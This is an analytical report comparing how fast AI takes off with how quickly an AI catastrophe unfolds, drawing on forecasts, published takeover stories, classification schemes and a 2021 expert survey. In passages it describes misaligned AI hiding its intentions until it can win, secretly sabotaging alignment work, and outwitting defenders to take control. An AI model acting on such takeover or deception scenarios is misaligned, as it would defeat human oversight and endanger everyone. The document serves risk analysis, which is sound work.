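Current forecasts suggest that a takeoff of a year or two is plausible but far from certain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts its estimates from an "automated coder", an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three. In the interview, his median was two years and his 80th percentile was about ten. These intervals probably overstate takeoff duration, D, because AI might automate coding before it matches people at most other cognitive tasks.

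The December model's median takeoff is slower than in the model behind *AI 2027*. The change depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. AI with better taste makes more progress from each experiment, but further progress also becomes harder. In the earlier model, each doubling of the speed-up AI gives to AI research took about 70% as long as the one before. In the typical case in the new model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving.

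If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months if each is 30% shorter than the last, and 13 years if each is 20% longer. Progress in the full model is faster than in the 13-year case because the model also includes growing supplies of computing power. Its results are also very uncertain. Doublings speed up through taste alone in 38% of its simulations.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for automated coding have moved earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A later update found that real progress was going at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also somewhat lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now includes the time developers need to train a new system before they can benefit from better software.

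That comparison tests the scenario's account of AI progress up to 2026. It can't test the long delay between superintelligence and harm, which depends on factories, politics and the AI's own plans. A forecaster could get every capability date right and still be wrong by a decade about when the harm would begin.

### How long adoption takes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that there is a limit to how fast people, organisations and laws can change. They compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came only after owners redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took decades.

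Businesses are buying AI quickly, but it still has far to spread. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. In the December 2025 model, the annual revenue of leading AI companies was about $20 billion, or roughly one five-thousandth of a $100 trillion world economy. If that revenue kept multiplying by 4.1 every year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this calculation some weight, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

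Revenue also doesn't measure how much more people produce. A company may buy an AI tool and get little from it, or save far more than it paid. Estimates for programming, where AI has spread quickly, vary widely. The research organisation METR found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as productive. It thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026, according to internal surveys reported by the AI Futures Project.

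The two surveys aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean. Staff may also overestimate the benefit of their own company's product. Kokotajlo settled on a speed-up of about 2 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole.

Faster coding also speeds up research as a whole by a smaller factor. If coding takes up 40% of a project and becomes four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this to only 1.7 times, because the remaining work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish, would take as long as before.

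But AI companies can use a new model to help build the next one immediately, without waiting for other businesses to adopt it. Anthropic, for example, began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Adoption across the economy could therefore take decades while AI research accelerates within a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about electricity is good evidence about how long economic change takes, but much weaker evidence that D will be long.

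### Which delays a catastrophe could avoid

A delay in adopting AI postpones a catastrophe only if the catastrophe depends on wide adoption. This follows from Kokotajlo's distinction between the delay before AI transforms the economy and the delay before it brings about a point of no return.

The Flash Economy depends on adoption at almost every step. If companies took ten years to let AI negotiate for them, DAOs couldn't have deals with nearly every major company by day 150. A catastrophe in which AI systems wreck the infrastructure they run also requires that people first put them in charge of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is reassuring about both scenarios, at least while people remain cautious about handing over control.

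Slow adoption by businesses is less reassuring in *AI 2027*, where the AI needs the trust of one company, a ten-member committee and a fairly small group of senior officials. It reaches the wider public only in mid-2028, after people have probably lost their last chance to stop it. Most businesses could have kept their old software throughout 2027 without changing that outcome.

Regulation can also delay benefits without delaying harm. In the scenario, new medicines still move through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace, even after superintelligence, but the AI's rise to power doesn't depend on those approvals. For factories, however, governments create special economic zones and waive the usual rules to speed up construction. If ordinary planning rules had applied, they could have delayed both the economic boom and the attack.

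The need for robots, power stations and chip factories is therefore one of the stronger reasons to expect a delay after a fast takeoff, provided the AI wants to survive without people. In the discussion of Buterin's critique, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, disagreed about how much people could do with that time. Davidson argued that physical construction and a takeover would take years, so an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one might still catch up in time to help defend against it. Kokotajlo thought six months would probably be too far behind, because the leading AI could use its advantage to outwit or sabotage the defenders. He also doubted that a rival company would have an aligned AI at all, since making one safe might set the company back by more than three months.

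## How the two speeds influence each other

Takeoff duration (D) and unfolding time (U) are separate quantities, but they could be correlated in practice, as height and weight are. If fast takeoffs nearly always led to sudden catastrophes and slow takeoffs to gradual ones, the mixed cases would be possible but hardly worth planning for.

### What a fast takeoff changes

The most direct link is through research and construction. An AI that needs robots before it can attack will have a shorter wait if it can design and build them quickly. If the harm comes from factories spreading over farmland, faster construction also shortens U.

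But this link depends on how capable the AI is when it starts building, not on how quickly it became that capable. A superintelligence that arrived after a ten-year takeoff could build as fast as one that arrived after six months, and it might have less left to build. Suppose it needs 100 million robots. After a ten-year takeoff, companies might already have made them. After a six-month takeoff, there might be only a million, and if that number doubled every four months, the AI would have to wait about 27 months. The harm would still come sooner after human-level AI with the faster takeoff, in less than three years instead of ten, but the delay between superintelligence and the harm would be longer.

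Takeoff speed also affects how many systems lead the field. A developer's three-month lead over its rivals is 2.5% of a ten-year takeoff but half of a six-month one. The post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for slow takeoff but concedes that it would probably involve more developers and spread powerful models more widely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI of roughly human level across most tasks.) If a fast takeoff leaves only a few leading systems, perhaps all copies of one model, they are more likely to fail or rebel together, which raises the chance of a sudden onset.

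Both halves of that argument are open to doubt. A three-month lead shrinks if rivals speed up too, which Kokotajlo found he had overlooked in his own argument about decisive leads. A slow takeoff also doesn't guarantee that AI systems will be varied, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers even when different companies built them. And a slow takeoff gives companies years to connect AI systems to one another and to essential services, so one failure can set off others. The onset could therefore be sudden after a fast takeoff because the systems are similar, or after a slow one because so much depends on connected systems. It is unclear which effect is larger.

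A fast takeoff also leaves less time for small accidents that people can learn from. Suppose an accident serious enough to change the rules happens once every two years on average. A ten-year takeoff would include about five. A six-month takeoff would have only a 22% chance of including at least one, and it would probably be over before a new rule took effect. This is a good reason to think that a fast takeoff makes a catastrophe more likely, but we can infer little about U from it. People who had learned from many accidents might be able to contain a failure and slow it down, or they might have fixed every kind of failure except the kind that comes without warning.

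### A slow decline that might be short

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that requires no AI rebellion. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI becomes more powerful, it pursues measurable goals so effectively that achieving them no longer gives people what they really want. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and human reasoning can't compete with systematic manipulation. People try to correct the problem, but by then millions of systems are counteracting their efforts, and there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

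This seems to be a clear example of gradual onset. But in the comments, Carl Shulman, who researches AI risk, complained that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would seize control. An article in Vox had described the story that way.

Christiano agreed that the first part was misleading in one respect. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity (an explosive acceleration in technology), so people's loss of control would get worse quickly, and the period could look "pretty brief" to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. A robot takeover would come soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, depending on how early things went wrong. Christiano had described the slow part because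 it was the last time people could have changed the outcome.

A simple model shows how much accelerating progress could shorten such a decline. Suppose that the decline requires as much social and technological change as would occur in 20 years at the pace when the harm begins, and that the pace then keeps doubling.

| How often the pace of change doubles | Length of the decline |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 20 years |
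| Every five years | 9.6 years |
| Every year | 3.9 years |
| Every six months | 2.4 years |

Each row involves the same amount of harm, so people living through the decline might experience it as a long series of changes even if it lasted less than four years. This is the best argument that a fast takeoff shortens U, but it applies only to harm that keeps pace with technology. A decline that depended on elections, falling birth rates or one generation replacing another would speed up much less. Christiano's claim about timing was also an expectation that he didn't derive from a model.

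Shulman expected the slow part to be short for a different reason, which was that he thought partial loss of control was unstable. If people still had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo earlier damage, such as the effects of Facebook's software maximising clicks. If they could no longer undo the damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Shulman could imagine one exception, in which AI takes over some countries before the rest solve alignment. For example, the United States and China might lose control to their own AI systems while Japan kept control of its systems, and the AI-controlled and human-controlled states might then both survive.

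An unstable situation can last a long time, as when an insolvent company keeps trading for years. Shulman's argument gives a reason to expect one extreme or the other, but it doesn't establish how soon that would happen. His example of click-maximising software also suggests that "immediately" is too strong, because people knew about the harm for years without reversing most of it, although they didn't have advanced AI to help them.

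### What "gradual" means in *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to paying for labour. Consumer spending, funded largely by wages, is about 70% of output. If AI replaces most workers, companies will no longer need them as staff and have less reason to serve them as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

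In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people's share of economic influence shrinks, but they might remain rich for a while. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues contrast gradual disempowerment with a sudden loss of control, caused either by a jump in AI capabilities or by a coordinated betrayal. "Gradual" therefore means that people lose control through many small replacements, without a decisive event. None of the six core claims in their argument specifies a timescale, and they point out that societies have changed radically within a few years in the past. Companies could replace their staff by the same mechanism over thirty years or eighteen months. The argument does assume that AI progress is incremental, but incremental progress can be fast.

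A faster takeoff would probably speed up parts of this process. Companies that kept people in charge would fall behind sooner. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and companies to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. The decline could then begin before AI could do the work, so the mere expectation of a fast takeoff might bring the first harm forward and make U longer.

U could be long if losing influence counts as large-scale harm, but short if only hunger and homelessness count, because prosperity could hide most of the decline. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In that account, society could weaken for years and then collapse suddenly.

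Tom Davidson doubts that the process would disempower everyone unless AI was misaligned. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would own shares and other assets, and AI could invest on their behalf. More likely, a few people would end up with most of the power. Davidson also asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would let competition ruin them when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

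Another of Davidson's objections bears directly on U. The process is most distinctive when AI is misaligned enough to fail people but not enough to seize power. During the several years it takes, people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. The decline could stop if this work succeeded, but if the systems secretly sabotaged it, the problem would become an ordinary AI takeover. Like Shulman, Davidson concludes that the intermediate state may not last, and he adds that it might end quickly because the AI systems would work so fast.

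A century of thinking could still produce much less than a century of progress if experiments had to wait for computing power. Davidson also accepts that the intermediate state might persist. Alignment might become harder as AI took on more complex work, people might prefer systems that flattered them, and rival countries might have no way to check each other's AI. When he tried to make the strongest version of the paper's argument, he found it more convincing than he expected.

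Harm can also affect takeoff. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual decline underestimate resistance and conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike over the use of AI. Such conflict could slow a decline, reverse it or turn it into a sudden crisis.

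The conflict could even start before the AI that people fear exists. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. Similarly, a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If such a reaction led governments to restrict AI, D would be longer. Governments would have time to do this if the onset were gradual, but might not if it were sudden. But Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so these precedents are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed.

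### Does a slow takeoff give society time?

Some people conclude that society will have time to respond because takeoff won't be fast. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) found this argument among guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and group them by the mechanism each relied on. The revised study covers 493 episodes, up to March 2026. In one group of optimistic arguments, AGI needs specialised computing infrastructure that takes years to build, so takeoff won't be fast, and society will be able to observe, debate and respond to early signs.

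Only two guests made that argument, while ten saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. But a broader version of the question is central to the debate. Truong and colleagues found that one of the basic disagreements between the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy was whether capabilities would arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of the pair's other disagreements followed from it. Forecasts made up only 11% of the premises in the debate about existential risk but 26% of the points where optimists and pessimists first diverged.

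*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the best case for the inference, and it is a strong one. It argues that governments usually write rules in response to events, so the time they can use best is after very powerful systems appear but before AGI. Safety researchers could test those systems directly instead of guessing what they would be like. People would have time to learn how to use AI well and protect themselves from its harms. If progress was continuous as well as slow, capabilities would be less likely to jump past existing safeguards, and each generation of AI could help align the next.

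The post also explains why some people want to develop AI sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that starting earlier would make takeoff slower, because less unused computing power would be available for a sudden leap. One commenter estimated that a pause gains about six months now but loses three months later. Another guessed that for alignment research, time during takeoff is ten times as valuable as time before it. If both were right, skipping the pause would give up six months now to gain three later months worth thirty of today's. If later time were only one and a half times as valuable, skipping the pause would be a loss. Another commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't just choose a slow one.

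Even if takeoff is slow, its length doesn't determine how much time people will have to act. A comment on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests a more useful interval, from when senior government officials realize what is coming to when AI systems are capable of taking over the world. If takeoff lasts ten years and AI could take over in year 6, officials who realize this in year 7 are a year too late. In a two-year takeoff, they would have 15 months if an early scare alerted them in month 3 and AI couldn't take over until month 18.

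People might also notice takeoff late if they rely on growth figures. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a simple model in which world output is the sum of human output and AI output. If AI output tripled every year, it would be less than 4% of human output three years before the two were equal, then 11%, 33%, 100% and 300% in successive years. By Christiano's test, this case is on the border between slow and fast takeoff. Someone watching only the economy would see little unusual until the last two or three years.

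The inference has a more serious weakness if misaligned systems behave well until they can win, because years without an incident during a slow takeoff then provide little evidence of safety. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems are waiting for an opportunity to rebel. If waiting systems had a 10% chance each year of revealing themselves, ten years without an incident would reduce that estimate to about 8%. If they never revealed themselves, it should stay at 20% however long the takeoff lasted. People might relax anyway. Six of the podcast's guests argued that the absence of past catastrophes makes people complacent.

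Early accidents would help only if developers fixed the cause instead of patching the failures people noticed. A slow takeoff would give them more time to find a real solution, but also more time to become dependent on systems they had only patched.

### Which links are well argued

The best-supported link is that faster technological progress speeds up any harm that spreads through technology, such as the construction of factories or the replacement of workers. This follows from how such harm works, although the size of the effect is unknown. There is also a good argument that a fast takeoff leaves less time for accidents, regulation and safety research, but this mainly affects how likely a catastrophe is, rather than how fast it unfolds.

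A fast takeoff would plausibly produce fewer and more similar systems. The idea that this would make the onset of a catastrophe sudden is more of a guess, because a slow takeoff could also lead to correlated failures by a different route. Shulman and Davidson give good reasons to doubt that a partial loss of control would last, but their estimates of how quickly it would end are also guesses. Christiano's expectation that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will arrive only shortly before explosive growth is a guess too.

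A fast takeoff could shorten or lengthen the wait between superintelligence and harm, depending on how much an AI would still have to build. A slow takeoff gives people a better chance to prepare, but it is not a good reason to expect a gradual catastrophe.

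## Which speed published classifications sort on

Researchers who sort AI catastrophes into types often call them "fast" and "slow", or "decisive" and "accumulative". Most of these labels are based on something other than how quickly the harm unfolds, so a catastrophe with a sudden onset can be classed as "slow".

### A jump in capabilities

In 2021, two researchers compared seven prominent stories of AI takeover. They defined takeover as AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards coming to make the most consequential decisions about the future. They needed only three variables to tell the stories apart: speed, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what kind of misaligned goals the systems have.

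In this classification, "speed" means whether AI capabilities jump within a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest. It therefore describes takeoff, and it depends on both duration and discontinuity, so a short takeoff without a jump would not count as "fast".

Two of the stories have a jump. One is the classic superintelligence story, in which a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. The other is Critch's Flash Economy. The "slow" group contains both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, his *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Kokotajlo's account of a decisive lead in a soft takeoff, and Critch's Production Web.

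The "slow" and "fast" groups each contain at least one story in which the catastrophe's onset doesn't match the label. Part II of *What failure looks like* is "slow" because AI improves steadily for years, but it ends in a chain reaction of failures. The Flash Economy is "fast" because its systems become extremely capable within months, but people die as farmland, water and oxygen gradually run out.

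The two researchers treated the point of no return as a separate variable and expected it to vary widely within the "slow" group. In Part I, the systems' goals are close enough to what people want that the world keeps looking fairly good, and the outcome becomes irreversible at no particular moment. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the point of no return comes earlier, once the systems can control what people and sensors see. It comes earlier still in the Production Web, because those systems don't need human approval and can use up vital resources as soon as nobody can stop them. It comes earliest in Part II, where the systems only have to keep people from taking back control.

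That order doesn't match the order of onset speeds either. The Production Web and Part II both have an early point of no return, but harm is gradual in the first and sudden in the second.

In a follow-up, the researchers described "slow" scenarios as ones in which people take years to lose control, and "fast" ones as those in which AI gains capability over a much shorter period. Because the first description concerns how long the loss of control takes and the second how quickly AI gains capability, a story in which AI became superintelligent in six months and people then lost control over the next five years would fit both.

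### Critch's Production Web

Critch's labels combine the two speeds more openly. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a table that divides takeoffs by whether they are slow or fast and by whether they produce one AI-enabled superpower ("unipolar") or several ("multipolar"). Critch then introduces the Production Web and its variants as stories that "play out slowly", and gives "slow take-offs" as another name for such stories.

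A story's total length includes both the time before any harm and the unfolding time (U). The Flash Economy takes a few years at most if its factories spread as Critch describes. That is short for a whole catastrophe, but the harm could be unfolding for a large part of that time.

In the Production Web, companies run by output-maximising AI systems trade with one another until they form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. Regulators don't stop this, partly because the companies influence them and partly because shareholders and others with a stake in the companies are doing well. Eventually the network uses up resources that people, but not machines, need to survive.

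One objection raised in the discussion that followed this story is that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could also be fully automated, trade in the same network and produce at close to maximum efficiency. It is unclear when such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. If the objection is right, competition alone isn't enough to cause a catastrophe, and the systems' goals also have to be wrong. That would make the story less likely but wouldn't change how the harm would unfold if the story came true.

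Critch asks readers not to focus too much on how fast the technology takes off. He is more interested in processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps, and compares them to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front. Competitive pressure to produce is the process behind both the Production Web and the Flash Economy.

The pair is unusually useful for comparing the two speeds because takeoff lasts years in one story and months in the other, while people die of the same cause in both. Construction is probably faster in the Flash Economy, so its U may be somewhat shorter, but the catastrophe is still the exhaustion of resources rather than a surprise attack.

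### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides catastrophes by how AI causes them. In the decisive type, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative type, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

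A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligence, reaches almost every part of society and keeps accelerating in one direction. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems, each of which affects particular institutions, and the resulting problems make one another worse. Of these differences, only the way the disruption develops has much to do with time, and Kasirzadeh gives no durations for it. A diagram in the paper plots both types against time, but the time axis is purely illustrative, according to a footnote.

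An accumulative catastrophe can end in a very sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh compares a society at its threshold to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. In the paper's main example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids and communication networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, financial markets collapse, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

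In this example, U could be more than a decade or perhaps only weeks, depending on when large-scale harm begins. The economic disruption dates from the late 2020s, and losing 40% of jobs seems to count as large-scale harm, so the onset looks gradual. But Kasirzadeh defines the earlier disruptions as less severe ones that don't threaten humanity's existence by themselves. If we measure U from the first harm on the scale of the final collapse, it begins with the blackout, and the onset looks sudden.

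"Decisive" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls an existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history", meaning the point where humanity failed. A moment can be decisive because it settles the outcome, even if the consequences take a century to unfold. In that sense, the word is closer to the point of no return than to a short U. In *AI 2027*, the decisive moment is arguably the loss of control rather than the killing that follows.

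Kasirzadeh's division doesn't correspond to takeoff speed either. The accumulative type doesn't require superintelligence, so it could happen whether takeoff is fast, slow or never completed.

The engineering review *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* comes closer to measuring onset because one of its categories, the speed of loss of control, concerns what happens to people rather than how quickly AI improves. This speed ranges from instantaneous to several years. It matches U if losing control is itself the harm, but not if the harm comes later.

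The review also files the decisive and accumulative types under this category, but it labels them inconsistently. It describes an accumulative loss of control as a build-up of threats and vulnerabilities until a trigger point, when control is lost. By that description, the build-up may take years while the loss of control takes a moment. The review therefore labels the accumulative type by the length of the preparation but the decisive type by the length of the takeover.

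### Severity, recovery and intent

Other schemes don't try to sort by speed, though it is easy to read a speed into them. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research use two axes. Severity is how many people a loss of control affects and how badly, and persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
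- A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A *strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Persistence measures how hard the harm is to stop, so high persistence doesn't imply a long U. An attack that killed everyone in an afternoon would be maximally persistent because nobody could interrupt it, and so would an extinction that took fifty years. Both would count as strict losses of control.

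The two axes, severity and persistence, are also less separate than they look, because Stix and colleagues estimate both from economic damage and use the same figure for each. They argue that harm that is harder to interrupt lasts longer and so costs more. This is plausible for blackouts and recessions, but it fails when the harm is complete before anyone can respond.

Their choice of scenarios probably leaves out many gradual catastrophes. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but kept only the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price. Four of those end in human extinction. They excluded human disempowerment, the most common example of gradual harm, because its nature is so uncertain.

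Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He then divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones. The accidental cases have no typical onset speed. They include people becoming so dependent on AI over many years that they can't turn it off, and groups of AI systems using up electricity or money before anyone can intervene.

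Gruetzemacher separates these cases with another grid. One axis combines how quickly events unfold with how tightly the AI systems are connected, and it comes closest of any scheme here to measuring onset speed. The other axis is how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure. A "cascade event", which Gruetzemacher compares to a flash crash, unfolds quickly when AI is not deeply embedded. "Slow capture" unfolds over years when AI is deeply embedded, and people's skills and oversight waste away.

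Putting speed and tightness of coupling on one axis assumes that the two go together, and Gruetzemacher's own example casts doubt on that. Cascade events belong at the fast, tightly coupled end of the axis, yet the paper describes them as spreading among loosely coupled systems. It would be clearer to measure speed separately and treat tight coupling as one possible cause of it.

Gruetzemacher's scheme uses a different grid for adversarial cases, which are the catastrophes that most concern people who worry about misalignment. This grid replaces onset speed with the AI's strategic capability, so a powerful AI that seizes control in an hour goes in the same place as one that takes ten years, if both are equally embedded in infrastructure.

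The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss-of-control scenarios vary in how quickly they unfold, but doesn't sort them by speed. It concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. It mentions passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much, only in a footnote. An AI could spend years manoeuvring its way into power, as in the longer version of the story that Byrnes describes, so active loss of control can be slow. People could also give up control passively within months if companies adopted AI quickly enough.

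*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction between active and passive scenarios. It also distinguishes scenarios by whether one system or many are responsible and whether the loss of control is accidental or intentional. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ask who loses control and at what level. They say a person might lose control over a small matter while keeping it over more important ones, and one group might lose control while another keeps it. Neither scheme sorts scenarios by speed.

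The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* ranks losses of control on a numbered scale. At level 5, the highest, corrective measures no longer work and there is large-scale harm. This level is defined by severity rather than speed, so a ten-minute disaster and a ten-year decline could both reach it. The report also predicts that loss of control will most likely emerge over time rather than all at once.

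| Scheme | Labels | What they measure | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2021 classification of seven stories | Fast, slow | Whether AI capabilities jump | How long the harm takes |
| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* | Fast, slow | Takeoff, and how long the whole story takes | How much of that time is harm |
| Kasirzadeh | Decisive, accumulative | The causal route to catastrophe | How long the final collapse takes |
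| *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* | Instantaneous to years | The time taken to lose control, or the build-up to losing it | How long any later harm takes |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, bounded, strict | Severity and difficulty of stopping the harm | Both speeds |
| Gruetzemacher | Adversarial, accidental | Whether an AI deliberately undermines control | Takeoff in every case, and onset in adversarial cases |
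| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Active, passive | Whether AI undermines control or people give it up | Both speeds |

### The seven stories on two axes

The grid below sorts the seven stories by takeoff and onset. The rows follow the 2021 classification, and the columns depend on how each story describes the harm. A question mark means the choice of column is doubtful.

| | Sudden onset | Gradual onset |
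| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast takeoff | The superintelligence story (?) | The Flash Economy |
| Slow takeoff | *What failure looks like*, Part II; *Another (outer) alignment failure story*; a decisive lead after a soft takeoff (?) | *What failure looks like*, Part I (?); the Production Web |

The superintelligence story is a doubtful case because it is mainly about how an AI gains overwhelming power. The 2021 classification puts the point of no return at the intelligence explosion and treats what the AI does afterwards as relatively unimportant. In most versions of the story, extinction follows rapidly, but an AI that still needed human workers might not kill them for decades.

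The soft-takeoff story could go in either column because the leading AI might use its advantage to win a war or take over a government by lobbying. Part I is in the gradual column because no single event causes the loss of control, but Christiano later said this period might look brief from the outside.

The rows are uncertain too, because a takeoff without a jump can still be short. Kokotajlo imagined a soft takeoff 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, that takeoff would last between 18 months and 15 years, and many people would call an 18-month takeoff fast.

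In these stories, the takeoff label is a poor guide to how suddenly the catastrophe begins. If we accept every placement, one of the two fast-takeoff stories and three of the five slow-takeoff stories have a sudden onset. Without the doubtful placements, four stories remain. The only fast-takeoff story has a gradual onset, while two of the three slow-takeoff stories have a sudden one.

People wrote these stories to show different ways that AI could go wrong, and the 2021 classification included them because they were prominent. Counting them shows how the labels work, but not how likely each kind of catastrophe is, so we can't conclude from the count that slow takeoffs usually end suddenly.

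### What sorting does to a survey

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) gives some idea of how much the choice of label can matter. In August 2020, the researchers sent questions to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

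Three of the scenarios also appear in the grid. The table gives the average probability for each one and the group it falls into.

| Scenario | Average probability | Takeoff | Onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The superintelligence story | 16% | Fast | Sudden (assumed) |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | 16% | Slow | Sudden |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | 18% | Slow | Gradual |

Sorting the respondents' answers by takeoff speed classes 16% of the probability as fast and 34% as slow. Sorting the same answers by onset speed classes 32% as sudden and 18% as gradual. The first sorting makes it look as if respondents mostly expected a drawn-out catastrophe, and the second as if they mostly expected a sudden one.

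The totals are this report's calculation from the averages in Clarke and colleagues, who did not sort their results this way. They depend on the assumption that the superintelligence story ends suddenly. If it always ended gradually, the onset totals would be 16% sudden and 34% gradual. The sudden group stays larger as long as versions with a gradual onset make up less than about 44% of that story's probability.

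Part II is the only scenario in the table whose onset doesn't match its group. It is in the slow group but has a sudden onset, and it accounts for about a third of the table's probability. If we knew only that a catastrophe was in the slow group, we could infer almost nothing about its onset, because that group has 16% on sudden onset and 18% on gradual. If we knew it was in the fast group, a sudden onset would seem certain, but only because the survey had no option like the Flash Economy and because of the assumption about the superintelligence story.

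*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defines Part I to exclude cases in which the superintelligence story or Part II also happens. If respondents followed the definition, they didn't count a long decline that ended in a robot takeover under Part I. This makes the 18% a better estimate of purely gradual catastrophe than it would be without the exclusion, although the definition doesn't specify how long the loss of influence takes.

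About half of the probability went to war and misuse (26% together) and "other" (25%). The figures for all the scenarios are rounded and add up to slightly more than 100%. Some of these catastrophes would be sudden and some gradual, so even if every assumption about the first three scenarios is right, the total share for sudden onset could be anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths.

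The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. Respondents weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is more than six years old, so it is a better illustration of how sorting can mislead than a guide to what researchers think now.

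Since they began working on AI risk, 69% of the survey's respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence story. This, too, doesn't necessarily mean that they became less worried about a sudden catastrophe. A respondent who moved ten percentage points from that story to Part II would have become less worried about a fast takeoff but no less worried about a sudden onset.

### One axis or two

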